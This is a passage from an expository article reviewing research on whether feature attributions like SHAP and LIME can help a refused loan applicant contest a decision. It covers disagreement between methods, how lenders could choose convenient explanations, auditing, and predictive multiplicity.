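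The researchers chose that reading because published work on fairness uses attributions the same way. The theorem covers every reading, including division. For both lenders, dividing −0.15 by the income difference of −0.3 gives +0.5, which is correct for lender A but has the wrong sign for lender B.

### Where the methods do work

Dividing a feature's attribution by the difference in that feature gives the exact slope for linear models, which Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge by exempting them from the theorem. For the loan formula, it gives the exact slope for late payments but only a rough one for income. Dividing −0.132 by −0.3 gives 0.44, but the true slope at her credit history is 0.38. If she relied on 0.44, she would conclude that raising her income to about 0.705 was enough, but her score would then be 0.368 and the lender would refuse her again. The second approved applicant has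 the same income as she does, so the difference is zero and the division can't be done.

A lender could rule out dips like B's by guaranteeing that its score never falls as income rises. Attributions would then be a safer guide to which way the score would move, but the applicant wouldn't need them for that, because she would already know from the guarantee that a higher income can't lower her score.

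Newer tests give mixed results. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of 14 neural networks by hand so that each one detects a particular group of atoms in a molecule, so they knew which atoms an explanation should pick out. For 11 of the 14 networks, integrated gradients ranked all of those atoms above all the others in every molecule that contained the group. This result is much better than chance, and integrated gradients and SHAP also clearly beat two methods designed for this type of network.

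However, the researchers also tried another way of combining the information about atoms into a final output. Both ways classified the molecules perfectly, but with this one integrated gradients achieved a perfect ranking for only one network. They also built a network that detects its group reliably while integrated gradients spreads the credit across the whole molecule. The conditions also favoured integrated gradients. In these networks an input of zeros represents an absent atom, which provides a natural reference that credit data lacks. And the task was to find the inputs that the network uses, which is easier than predicting what would happen if they changed.

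Xie and Al-Moubayed measured how GPT-2 Small responded when they changed features inside it. Their results for single sentences are the closest to an applicant's position, since she receives an explanation of one case, not an average over many. Among features active in a sentence, the correlation between SHAP values and the direction of the measured effects was only 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network. Part of the mismatch may again be because SHAP was applied to the classifiers, not the language model.

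### Whether SHAP was ever meant to predict responses

Defenders of SHAP can accept all of this and reply that it has a different purpose. It divides the difference between two outputs, and the −0.15 is a correct division for both lender A and lender B. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) compares an explanation method, which turns a complicated function into a few numbers, to a statistic, which summarises data. Nobody should use such a number without knowing what it means, and the paper criticises researchers for often introducing new methods without discussing how to interpret them.

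The defence is mathematically sound, but accepting it means giving up the use many people want to make of the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others of which rules for admitting patients to cancer trials affected the results. Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule "had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure of survival. The theorem shows that such scores could not guarantee that a rule had no effect, though it doesn't show that Liu and others were wrong about any particular rule.

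In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make the more radical criticism that Shapley values fail even to measure which features mattered. They begin with minimal sets of features that guarantee a decision. Fixing all the features in such a set at a person's values makes the decision certain, whatever values the other features take, but fixing only some of them does not. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise.

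Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two features that can each be 0 or 1. The model returns these outputs:

| | Second feature = 0 | Second feature = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First feature = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First feature = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a person with 1 on both features, the first feature alone guarantees an output of 1, so the second is irrelevant. But if all four combinations are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. The first feature's value is 0 because fixing it raises the expected output by 0.25, from the average of 0.75, if it comes first in the order and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, and these effects cancel.

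Huang and Marques-Silva computed Shapley values for all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features to check how often the scores misrepresent which features are relevant. For 99.67 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero score in at least one case. For 61.72 percent, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one in at least one case, and for 11.90 percent, a relevant feature scored zero.

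These percentages count a function even if only one of its 16 cases goes wrong. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10 percent of individual cases. The same problem appeared in 3 to 59 percent of cases in decision trees trained on six benchmark datasets. Later work extends the finding from yes-or-no functions to models with continuous outputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) reports misleading scores even in models whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate.

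Some researchers defend SHAP on its practical record, pointing to thousands of citations and to discoveries in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour. A better defence is that relevance is only one meaning of "mattered". In the small example, learning that someone's second feature is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and SHAP correctly includes this information. But it does little to help the person in the example, because her output would not change if her second feature were wrong.

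Their remedy keeps Shapley's formula but gives a set of features a value of 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the first feature then scores 1 and the second scores 0. They compared their software's ranking of the top features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0 on images of handwritten digits and below 0.25 on five other datasets, but it reached 0.70 and 0.84 on two small ones. Their claim that the two rankings have essentially no correlation is therefore too strong.

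The corrected scores can be slow to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is computationally hard even for very simple types of model, so no measure that respects relevance can be fast in general.

These scores would also tell the loan applicant little. A higher income, a longer credit history or fewer late payments could each have got her the loan on its own, so only all three features together guarantee the refusal, and each would score one third. She would learn that an error in any of them might have changed the decision, but not whether the error she has evidence of changed it.

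### When similar people need different advice

Even a method that uses no reference cannot always give good advice about changes. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can meet two reasonable demands at once. The first is that an attribution should point towards a change that is within the person's reach and gets her what she wants, if there is one. The second is that it should be robust, so that a tiny difference between two people doesn't produce a large difference in their explanations.

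Their example is a model that returns the square of its only feature. Suppose people can change the feature by up to 2 and want to raise the output by at least 1. Anyone above 0.75 has to increase it, anyone below −0.75 has to decrease it, and people in between can do either. A robust attribution has to change gradually from negative to positive, so it is zero for someone in the middle group. That person gets no advice, although a change in either direction would work.

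Tim van Erven's trouble getting a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired a more realistic example. An imaginary website accepts photographs with enough contrast, measured as the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background. When the two are equally bright, either darkening or lightening the background would help. The researchers tried LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods on such a photograph, and none of them gave any useful direction.

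Bilodeau and colleagues point out that these failures occur where the right advice switches direction, whereas their theorem applies to any case. The result is still useful in practice. Two applicants with nearly identical files might find contradictory advice in their letters and conclude that the lender treated them arbitrarily. They could be wrong, because good advice sometimes has to change abruptly.

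Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness rather than recourse if they had to choose. Both are possible if the model is linear, or more generally if every mixture of two accepted applicants would also be accepted. For other models, they suggest listing several possible changes instead of one. The person with the rejected photograph could then learn that either a darker or a lighter background would get it accepted.

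### Flaws that nobody is looking for

People could easily recognise the flaw in the wolves and huskies experiment once they saw it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case where users don't know what to look for. They planted spurious signals in the training data (patterns that predict the right answer there but are otherwise unrelated to it) and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation.

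None of the three was effective when the user did not know the signal in advance. Signals that people can't easily see, such as a slight blur in the background, were especially hard to find. An attribution can highlight the background of a photograph without showing whether the model relies on blur or on grass.

Attributions also sometimes made a model appear to rely on a spurious signal when it did not. Someone contesting a decision has no objection to raise if the attribution misses a real flaw. If it leads her to object to a flaw that does not exist, the decision maker can refute her objection by running the model.

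### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that running the model many times can answer the questions that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, a tester changes that feature to random values within some range and watches for a change in the output. If the model ignores the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. If the model does respond, the probability of discovering it within n runs is

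1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest response worth finding, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. Suppose the tester moves a feature by up to 0.05, looks for a change of 0.01 in the output and knows that L is 1. Each run then has a 40 percent chance of success, and five runs give a 92 percent chance of at least one success.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. In the researchers' example, a tester checks whether a model responds to any combination of changes in ten pixels where a watermark might appear. The chance of success in one run falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so the tester needs roughly 20,000 runs to have a 90 percent chance of finding a response. The researchers also prove that no other way of choosing the runs could do much better in the worst case.

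Even 20,000 runs may be too few, because the formula assumes that the strongest response lies well inside the range. If it lies in a corner, where every pixel has changed as far as it can, the same reasoning gives about 22 million runs, although a tester who thought of this could try the corners first. The guarantee also depends on a limit to the model's slope, and boosted trees have no such limit because their output jumps.

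This many runs would be manageable for an ordinary credit model. At the speed Ribeiro and colleagues reported for LIME on a random forest, 20,000 runs would take about twelve seconds. Testing ten features separately would need only about 50 runs, but could miss a response that appears only when several features change together.

An applicant with a specific objection needs only one run of the model. If the lender agrees to run it without the stranger's late payments, the result will show whether they changed the decision. This does not solve the problem that Adebayo and colleagues found, however, because the tester still has to think of the right thing to change.

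## The case that the decision maker can choose the explanation

The applicant needs a clue about the right thing to change, and it usually comes from the lender. Both of the lender's possible accounts show late payments at −0.08, which would be enough to lead her to the stranger's entries in her file. But the lender could compare her with a third approved applicant, who has an income of 0.8, a credit history of 0.5 and late payments of 0.5, and who scores 0.50. Then her income contributes −0.132, her credit history −0.078 and her late payments nothing, because both applicants have the same value. All three contributions are correct, and the comparison is with someone who did get a loan, but the explanation gives her no reason to look at the one entry that is wrong.

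A lender might choose that comparison by chance. But *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a lender in a dispute has a motive to choose such an explanation deliberately, and that an outsider would struggle to show that the lender had done anything improper.

### When the two sides want different things

In a cooperative setting, everyone involved wants the system to work well, as when engineers debug their own model or a company builds a tool for detecting skin cancer with the doctors who will use it. If two methods explain a prediction differently, the people involved can learn from both explanations. A refused loan is an adversarial setting, because the applicant wants grounds to challenge the decision and the bank would prefer her to have none.

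Bordt and colleagues consider why people often trust explanations from other people. Someone who explains decisions to the same audience for years loses credibility by giving false reasons, if the audience can test them. But an applicant usually gets one letter about one decision and has no way to test the explanation.

A bank that lied could be caught, but they make the more troubling argument that it doesn't need to lie, because a complicated model has no single true list of how much each feature contributed. The bank can vary the method, its settings, the model and the reference data, and defend many of the resulting explanations as reasonable.

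The division into two settings is a little crude. A bank loses business when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it has some interest in discovering that the late payments were a stranger's. It has much less interest in revealing discrimination, the complaint Bordt and colleagues use as their example.

### What their experiments changed

Bordt and colleagues ran small experiments on public datasets, changing one choice at a time. On American census data with 12 features, they trained boosted trees that predicted with 87 percent accuracy whether a person earns over $50,000. They explained one person's prediction with four methods. SHAP attributed a large share to age. DiCE, which works from counterfactual explanations (small changes in the inputs that would have changed the decision), gave the most weight to capital gains.

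Next they kept SHAP and changed the model. A linear model and a random forest trained on diabetes records agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their explanations could differ even when both models made the same prediction for a patient. On breast cancer data, a classifier with 96 percent accuracy and one trained on random labels, with 36 percent accuracy, produced explanations that were hard to tell apart. An explanation can therefore look reasonable even when the model has learned nothing useful.

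Finally, they used an artificial population with two groups and changed only the reference data, keeping the same model and method. SHAP gave nearly all the attribution to one feature when it compared a person with her own group, and nearly all to the other feature when it compared her with everyone.

These experiments show what a provider could do, but they don't measure how often it would have a useful choice of explanations. Most of the evidence is charts for individual people. Bordt and colleagues also publish charts for the first people in each test set, rather than people they selected, and note that two methods may agree closely on one person and disagree completely on another.

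### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by asking 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement between explanations. Twenty-four thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

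The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The last column of the table shows each measure for the loan applicant's first two accounts. The first four measures use the top two features in each account, and the other two use all three.

| Measure | What it compares | Loan accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both lists contain | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists put in the same position | 0.5 |
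| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that come in the same order | 0 |

Both accounts rank late payments second, which is why they score 0.5 on four measures, but they rank her other features in opposite orders.

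Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on real data, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. For a neural network trained on the records of defendants scored by COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset, perhaps because it has 20 features and the COMPAS data has seven. It was even stronger for news articles, where most pairs of methods agreed on the position and sign of fewer than a tenth of the top words. For images, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when the features were large regions of a picture, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when the features were pixels.

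These results partly support Sarpong and Commey's view that methods often disagree because they calculate different quantities. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. Much of the disagreement between them therefore need not mean that either method is wrong.

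This point helps a scientist more than it helps the applicant. Bordt and colleagues anticipate it and respond that the differences between the quantities are what they want to show. A lender free to choose which quantity to report can still pick the one that suits it, and the applicant may never learn that there were others.

Even people who work with these methods have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often encountered such conflicts. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the conflicts that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0 percent of those that involved it. Some cited a method's theory or how recently it was published, and others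 preferred whichever explanation matched their intuition. Of the fourteen participants who had encountered conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five described no way of doing so, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

Newer measurements suggest that the choice matters more for the order of the features than for which features appear. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) is the closest to the applicant's case, since it concerns credit risk. It reports that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features when ranking importance across the whole dataset. But the feature LIME ranked first, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. These are overall rankings, so the differences for individual borrowers may be larger or smaller.

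*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) gives some reassurance. It compares KernelSHAP and LIME explanations of the same 120 cases before and after grouping numerical values into bands, and finds that the feature rankings barely changed. However, rerunning either method on an unchanged case also altered the scores, and for LIME, rerunning changed the ranking more than the grouping did.

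### Fixing the method leaves the model open

Even if a regulator required every lender to use SHAP, a lender could influence the explanation by choosing the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) shows this on a much larger scale than Bordt and colleagues did. Thackshanaramana trained four types of tree model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP rankings only in cases where all five made the same yes-or-no prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

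For defendants whom both types of model rated as high-risk, the main factor was typically prior convictions in the boosted tree model and age in the logistic regression. On the census data, the logistic regression's top three features often included sex, while the tree model's were marital status, relationship and occupation. "Relationship" in this dataset records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so it can also reveal sex. An auditor who read only the top three features might miss this, and flag the logistic regression for sex discrimination but pass the tree model.

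Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model, but the method may account for part of it. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. When it used LIME for both, on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP. Two models can also agree on a refusal while giving different probabilities, in which case each explanation may correctly describe its own model. Because of this kind of disagreement, a lender choosing between similarly accurate models could take their explanations into account, but the disagreement is not evidence that the lender has misdescribed the model it used.

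### What a provider could gain

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou describe how a provider might use this freedom while keeping every explanation technically correct. It could switch methods, adjust a method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it produced a convenient result. They give the example of one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm's explanation was that the applicant would have been approved with a bank account, while another's was that the applicant would have been approved with more investments. A third algorithm's explanation changed all 14 features, including the applicant's sex.

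The decision maker's most obvious gain is protection from liability. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan, even if belonging to the favoured group would also have got it for her. The maker of a self-driving car could point to a human error to draw attention away from a design fault.

A decision maker may also have reasons to choose an explanation other than hiding a fault in the model. An employer could give easy, practical advice to the candidates it wants to see again and discouraging advice to older candidates. A company could attach advertisements to its explanations, telling a rejected candidate that knowing a programming language would have helped and then selling her a course. A platform might give each group of users the explanation that fits what they already believe.

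Goethals and colleagues don't document a company that has carried out any of these scenarios. They acknowledge that a provider might select explanations for a good reason, such as to avoid reinforcing a stereotype, but they doubt that the provider should be allowed to decide this alone.

Developers can build discriminatory models whose attributions look harmless, and they can also train models so that different attribution methods agree about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This could help an engineer who wants consistent explanations, but a lender could then cite agreement that it had trained the model to produce.

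### Fixing the choices in advance

A simple remedy is to make the lender choose its method, settings and reference before it sees any applications. The lender could then no longer switch its reference to the third approved applicant just for the woman whose record included a stranger's late payments, or run LIME again because the first result was awkward.

The applicant would need some way to know that the lender had kept to its choice. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, offer one that keeps the model secret:

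1. The bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters calculated from its model. The string doesn't reveal the model, but the bank cannot later match it to a different one.
2. The bank also commits to the explanation settings or makes them public.
3. For each applicant, it sends the prediction, a LIME explanation and a cryptographic proof that it calculated the explanation correctly with that model and those settings.
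4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

LIME's random samples depend on one number from the bank and another from the applicant, so the bank can't keep drawing samples until it likes the result. In tests on three standard datasets, producing a proof for a neural network with standard LIME took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds, which would be practical for loans.

The proof shows that the bank followed its procedure, but the bank still chooses the procedure. If it had used the third approved applicant as everyone's reference from the start, late payments would get a contribution of zero for anyone whose value was 0.5. The proof also doesn't establish that the inputs are true, so it would still be valid if the file contained a stranger's payments.

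A regulator could reduce this freedom by prescribing the procedure. Sarpong and Commey report that the current recommendation for tabular data is to use interventional TreeSHAP by default, and to discuss conditional values where features are correlated for a meaningful reason. Requiring this would settle two of the lender's choices if its model used trees. Someone would still have to choose a reference to suit a refused borrower, and no single reference would suit every complaint.

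### Reporting the choices

Goethals and colleagues see full disclosure of the method and settings as a short-term measure until governments agree on standards. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist would provide that disclosure. The applicant, or more likely an adviser, would see that the reference person also had late payments of 0.5 and could ask for another comparison. Because the checklist covers random seeds and the variation between runs, it would also show how much of a score was due to chance.

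The lender could still make a self-serving choice, and the report would describe only the explanation the lender sent. Unless the rules require the lender to list the alternatives it tried, nobody outside the lender will know how many comparisons it ran.

Thackshanaramana suggests that providers also calculate how much an explanation depends on the choice of model. The proposed score is the average rank correlation between several models' explanations for the same prediction. When the score was above 0.7, the chance that another model would agree with the others was 89.2 percent, compared with 34.1 percent when it was below 0.5. A provider could send low-scoring cases to a human reviewer.

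### Giving auditors access

Refused applicants might pool their letters to check a lender's explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows why this could fail. It treats a local explanation as a simple rule that should hold within some region around a person. To test the rule, an auditor who can't run the model needs to see decisions about other people in that region. The number of decisions the auditor must collect is roughly inversely proportional to the region's size.

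These regions can be tiny when there are many features. In one artificial example, any straight-line explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers a share of the population no larger than 3^(1−d), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one person in a billion. The example was designed to be difficult to explain, and the framework doesn't cover Shapley values. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think some rule-based explanations of small tables can be audited. For complex models, they conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model.

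Bordt and colleagues agree about the access but conclude that examiners who can run the model have no use for the lender's explanations. They should instead test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on data of their own choosing. *XAudit* (2022) partly answers this by showing that explanations can reduce how many times an auditor needs to run the model. For a linear model, a single counterfactual explanation (the nearest input with the opposite outcome) can reveal whether a feature matters, because it differs from the original input in the direction of the model's weights. But that result concerns counterfactuals rather than attributions, and the auditor would have to trust that the lender had supplied the nearest one.

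Explanations may be more useful when the regulator designs them. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, simulated this with credit records. Their lender trained boosted trees on more than 200,000 borrowers and over 500 features. Without regulation, it was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. The regulator saw only a summary of the model based on a few variables, and it restricted the lender to models whose summaries looked acceptable. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the summary described the model's average behaviour, and almost to zero when it focused on differences between groups.

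The simulation assumes that the regulator receives a true summary of the model in use, which a real auditor would have to ensure. It also measures fairness across a population. An auditor with full access could catch a fabricated explanation or a large gap in approvals, but couldn't know that one applicant's late payments belonged to someone else. Even with the source code and training data, the auditor couldn't determine which accurate explanation the lender should have sent that applicant, because no attribution is uniquely correct.

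### Using models that people can read

If the decision maker used a model simple enough to read and published it, nobody would have to choose a method for explaining it. An applicant who had the loan formula could recalculate her score without the late payments instead of relying on attributions. She couldn't do this if the lender kept the formula secret, however simple it was.

Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. A lender using such a model would still choose the features, the training data and one model from the many that fit about equally well. But a complaint about those choices would be about the rule that produced the decision, rather than a summary of it.

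Using a simple model may also have drawbacks. When Blattner and colleagues restricted their simulated lender to a very simple model, it predicted default considerably less well, and the approval gap shrank by only 1.0 point. A regulator mainly concerned with that gap would have done better with the complex model and a well-chosen summary. The refused applicant might still prefer the simple model, because she could check her own score.

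## The case that contesting needs other kinds of evidence

If the applicant had the lender's formula, she could check that the lender had applied it correctly, but she still wouldn't know whether the formula was right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations can't settle that question because they only describe how a model behaves. A person who contests a decision needs evidence that it is wrong, and Freiesleben and colleagues think most of that evidence has to come from outside the explanation.

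### What makes a refusal wrong

They judge decisions by the decision maker's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so by its own aims it makes a mistake whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid. They call such a refusal normatively contestable. The bank also commits to lending whenever a person's chance of repayment, given their features, exceeds its threshold. A refusal that breaks this rule is epistemically contestable.

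A decision can follow the rule correctly and still be wrong about the person. Suppose 40 of every 100 people with a certain record repay, and the bank lends only when the chance of repayment is above one half. Refusing all 100 follows the rule, but 40 of them would have repaid.

Two weaker findings concern people whose features are close to the applicant's. The model may make a wrong decision about one of them ("somewhere contestability"), or it may estimate someone's chance wrongly, even if this doesn't change the decision ("somewhere inaccuracy"). If the record is accurate, a wrong decision about the applicant implies both. Neither finding implies that the decision about the applicant is wrong, and most models are wrong somewhere near almost everyone.

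Most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant benefits from being able to appeal to standards the lender already accepts. But the framework doesn't help a young adult who thinks it unfair to reward a long credit history at all. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside.

### What an absurd explanation proves

Selbst and Barocas expect explanations to help when a model's behaviour clashes with what people know. Freiesleben and colleagues produced such a clash with a decision tree trained on German credit records. The tree refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, and LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight. (The tree was an easy target. They let it grow without limit, and its accuracy was 68 percent, slightly less than a lender would achieve by approving everybody.)

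Their theorem on LIME covers the best case for the applicant, in which her intuition is correct. Suppose the chance of repayment never falls as feature k rises, yet LIME gives that feature a negative weight w. Suppose also that LIME samples only from her neighbourhood and varies each feature independently. The model is then inaccurate somewhere in that neighbourhood if

average of [g(z) − f(z)]² < variance of wzₖ

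where f is the model, g is LIME's linear fit, z is a sampled case and zₖ is its value for the feature. The left side measures how badly LIME fits the model.

The proof first assumes that the model is right about everyone nearby, so its output never falls as the feature rises. The closest such function to a falling line is flat, and the average squared gap between the two is the variance of the line. LIME's error would therefore be at least that large, so if it is smaller, the model must be wrong about someone nearby.

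This is the weakest of their findings, and their counterexample shows why it can't overturn a decision. The model has one feature, x, which lies between 0 and 1 and equals the true chance of repayment. The lender approves people whose estimated chance is above 0.5, but its model estimates that chance as 2x when x is at most 0.5 and 2 − 2x when x is higher. An applicant with x = 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8. LIME fits the model perfectly there and gives a slope of −2, which is absurd because a higher x means a better borrower. Yet the model correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7, since their true chance of repayment is above 0.5.

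That person has no refusal to contest, but the example is easy to adapt. If the model estimates 1 − 2x up to 0.5 and 2x − 1 after that, it refuses both of these people:

| Value of x | True chance | Model's estimate | Slope from LIME | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −2 | Correct |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +2 | Wrong |

The first person has no grounds to contest the decision, even though their explanation is absurd, while the second has strong grounds but an explanation that would give nobody a reason to object.

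Counterfactual explanations have a similar limit. In the original example, the model refuses someone at 0.2 and would approve someone at 0.26. If two people that similar deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but here the mistake is the approval, not the refusal. A third method, Anchors, finds conditions that nearly always determine the model's decision for similar cases. If those conditions conflict with a correct belief about what should determine the decision, that again shows only that the model is wrong about someone similar.

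All three results also require the intuition to be correct, and sensible intuitions are often wrong. A very high income may be associated with irregular self-employment and a lower chance of repayment. A lender may also be right to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, even if they are otherwise similar.

Freiesleben and colleagues reject treating Shapley values as reasons for and against a decision, though they argue this in a footnote and don't prove a theorem about SHAP. Even the version they find most promising relies heavily on the model's output for cases far from the applicant, and they conclude that it can't reliably detect even an inaccuracy near her. For Lender C, one of the invented lenders that looked only at income, the applicant's lower income had a contribution of +0.15 because of how the lender scored people near the reference person's income, not near hers.

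### When equally good models disagree

The first proposed alternative to feature attribution is evidence of predictive multiplicity. A lender that retrains its model with a different random seed or slightly different settings will often get one that is just as accurate overall but gives some applicants a different answer. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask why anyone should have to accept a refusal from one model when an equally accurate one would have approved the applicant.

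Freiesleben and colleagues turn this question into a number. Suppose the lender produces 100 equally well-supported models by the same process, and 30 of them approve the applicant. Her features either warrant approval or they don't. If they do, the 70 models that refuse her are wrong, and if they don't, the 30 that approve her are wrong. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her:

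P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The 100 models are a sample of those the process could produce, so the 30 percent figure has a margin of error of about nine points.

The theorem gives at least a 30 percent chance of a mistake before the lender draws a model. It doesn't give the chance that the applicant's refusal is wrong, because the lender has already drawn a model that refuses her. If her features warrant refusal, the mistaken models are the 30 that approve, and the lender isn't using any of them. If her features warrant approval, her refusal is certainly wrong. The split between the models doesn't show which of these is true. She can fairly say that the lender's way of choosing a model is unreliable for people with her record, which is a good reason for someone to look at her case again.

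The theorem also assumes that her record is accurate. If her record included the stranger's late payments, all 100 models might refuse her, and the bound would be zero. Even when the record is accurate, models that all agree can be making the same mistake.

Models can reach different decisions about an applicant because their estimates are all close to the threshold, or because the estimates are far apart. In the first case, the lender can reasonably reply that she is borderline and that the threshold has to be set somewhere. That reply is much weaker if one model estimates her chance of repaying at 20 percent and another at 80 percent.

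*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) defines a person's conflict ratio as the share of models that disagree with the majority prediction for that person, and finds that a few hundred models are often enough to detect disagreement. On the COMPAS records, an exhaustive search found over two million good decision trees, and for 52 percent of people at least one tree's prediction differed from the rest. A sample of 500 trees showed disagreement for 48 percent.

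The models need to differ in their training data as well as their settings. In an artificial population where half the cases had random outcomes with even odds, 10,000 models trained on one fixed sample missed much of the disagreement, while 200 trained on resampled data found most of it.

However, in that test and another on American employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted any model within ten percentage points of the best one's accuracy. For the employment data, the best model reached 78 percent, so the minimum was about 68 percent. A lender could fairly deny that two models this far apart in accuracy are equally well supported. The ratio also depends on the type of model, so an applicant's figure for decision trees may not hold for neural networks.

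### Whether the disagreement can last

The applicant's argument assumes that the data can't settle which model is better. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that for large disagreements they can:

1. Take the people to whom one model gives a clearly higher chance than the other.
2. Measure how many of them actually repaid.
3. Correct whichever model's average is wrong for that group.
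4. Repeat, also using groups where the first model's estimates are lower, until the two models rarely disagree.

Suppose model A predicts that 60 percent of a large group will repay, model B predicts 40 percent, and 58 percent do. Raising model B's estimates for that group by 18 points makes it more accurate. Each correction like this reduces a model's squared error, so repeating them wherever the models disagree must eventually produce two models that almost agree about almost everyone. The corrected models may no longer be of the type the lender started with. Roth and colleagues think equally accurate models seem irreconcilable mainly because developers search within one type.

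Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tried the procedure on five datasets, including the German credit records. The paired models soon made almost identical predictions. A lender could therefore remove most of this kind of evidence before anyone applied for a loan, and this would be legitimate because the procedure would also improve its models.

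Agreement between models doesn't show that their predictions are true, as Roth and colleagues stress. If it rains on half of all days, two forecasters who say "50 percent" every morning will agree, even if a better forecaster could say which days will be wet. A lender also sees repayments only from people it approved, so if its models disagree mostly about people it usually refuses, it has few outcomes for judging which model is right.

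Some people's cases will remain in dispute. Roth and colleagues suggest sending these cases to experts or giving the people the benefit of the doubt, which is feasible because there are so few of them. Under the second policy, the applicant with 30 models in her favor would get her loan.

Other scholars doubt that she has a grievance. Black and colleagues report Pauline Kim's view that nobody is entitled to the choice of one model over an equally accurate alternative. They also report Creel and Hellman's argument that arbitrariness is a problem only when every lender uses the same algorithm and one person is shut out everywhere. Black and colleagues reply that accuracy doesn't require the lender to give her a particular prediction either, so the lender needs some other reason for its choice. They want developers to write down what a model must achieve besides accuracy, and then combine the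 predictions of the models that qualify.

If the lender did this by majority vote, the applicant would lose 70 to 30. The bound would no longer apply, because nobody would be drawing a model at random. The lender could also explain why it relied on that answer.

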